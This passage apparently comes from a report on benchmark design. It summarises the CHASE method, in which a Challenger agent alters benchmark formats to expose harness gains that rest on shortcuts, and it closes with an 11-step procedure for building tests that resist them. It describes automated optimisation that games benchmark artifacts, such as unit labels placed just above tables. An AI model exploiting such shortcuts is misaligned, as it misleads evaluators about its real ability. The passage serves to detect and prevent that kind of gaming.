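Held-out items can't expose a shortcut that works on every item in a benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, in which agents answer questions from US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95.2% of the statements of units, such as "in thousands of dollars", appear on the line directly before a table. A model whose harness instructs it to look just above each table will usually find the units. This also works on held-out questions, because they use the same documents.

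Their method, CHASE, has one AI agent improve the harness while another looks for a version of the benchmark in which the improvement disappears. Each round works as follows:

1. A coding agent called the Proposer edits the harness around a fixed model to raise the score.
2. A second agent, the Challenger, writes a program that changes how the benchmark presents its tasks, such as the order of fields in a tool's output. The questions, answers, evidence and scoring rule stay the same.
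3. Automatic checks reject any change that alters a task or its answer.
4. Both the new harness and the original one run on fresh tasks, with and without the change, to measure how much of the gain is lost.
5. If the loss is large enough, the altered benchmark goes into an archive. Later harnesses must keep nearly all of their gain on every version in the archive.

The measure is:

lost gain = (new − original harness on the released benchmark) − (new − original harness on the altered one)

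Subtracting the original harness's score matters because a change of format may make the tasks harder for any harness.

On OfficeQA, the first new harness gained 8.2 points but scored 5.1 points below the original when the Challenger changed the format of the search results. Every harness from the second round also failed the archive's requirement, so CHASE went back to the original. The third round produced a harness that gained 4.1 points and met the requirement.

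The next table compares the final harness with one from HarnessEvolve, a method that checks its improvements only on held-out tasks. Syn-Ledger is an artificial set of bookkeeping tasks with shortcuts that the researchers planted and could remove. SWE-Bench Pro tests programming.

| Benchmark | Original harness | HarnessEvolve | CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger, released | 81.9% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
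| Syn-Ledger, shortcuts removed | 15.2% | 18.3% | 38.3% |
| OfficeQA, released | 68.0% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| OfficeQA, altered | 64.5% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, released | 56.2% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, altered | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The clearest result is on Syn-Ledger, where HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 11.7 points to 3.0 without the shortcuts, while CHASE's rose from 5.3 to 23.1. But the CHASE harness still lost almost 49 points without them, so most of its released score depended on the shortcuts.

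The other results are less certain. SWE-Bench Pro had only 21 final tasks, and the differences on OfficeQA were much smaller than the margins of error. CHASE also had an advantage on the altered versions because they were in its archive when it selected its harness, while HarnessEvolve had not used them. A fairer comparison used 90 questions about a separate set of documents that neither method had used. CHASE scored 30.4% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%, a statistically significant difference. CHASE also scored highest on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

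A search may find no damaging version only because it was too weak, as with attacks on image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts, but they assume that applying the archived changes one after another would remove every shortcut, which nobody can check on a real benchmark.

### A procedure for building a test

1. Write down the claim that the score should support. List the cheapest ways to get a high score without the ability, and estimate what each would cost a developer.
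2. Collect items from several sources, and keep at least one source and one format out of everything that developers can see. Divide the rest into practice items, items for the leaderboard and a sealed final set.
3. Submit an empty answer, the commonest answer, and answers from a system that lacks the essential part of the input. If any of them scores well above chance, change the items and try again.
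4. Have people solve a sample of the items and check the labels, especially if a program wrote them.
5. Vary the seeds, layouts and opponents between runs, and clear any memory that the task doesn't require.
6. Choose the ranking rule before seeing results. Calculate how many datasets each strong contender would have to train on to take the lead, and how much the ranking changes when someone adds copies of a model.
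7. Allow one account per developer, report only improvements larger than the noise, and keep every submitted score public.
8. Where the weights are available, train all the models on the same practice items and publish their scores before and after.
9. Publish results item by item, so that others can test whether a gain is statistically significant.
10. When a system makes a large gain, search for valid changes to the test that remove it. Confirm them on fresh items, and report scores on the altered versions beside the original.
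11. Open the sealed set once, for systems that are already finished. Then replace it, and run a few old systems on the new edition to link the two scales.
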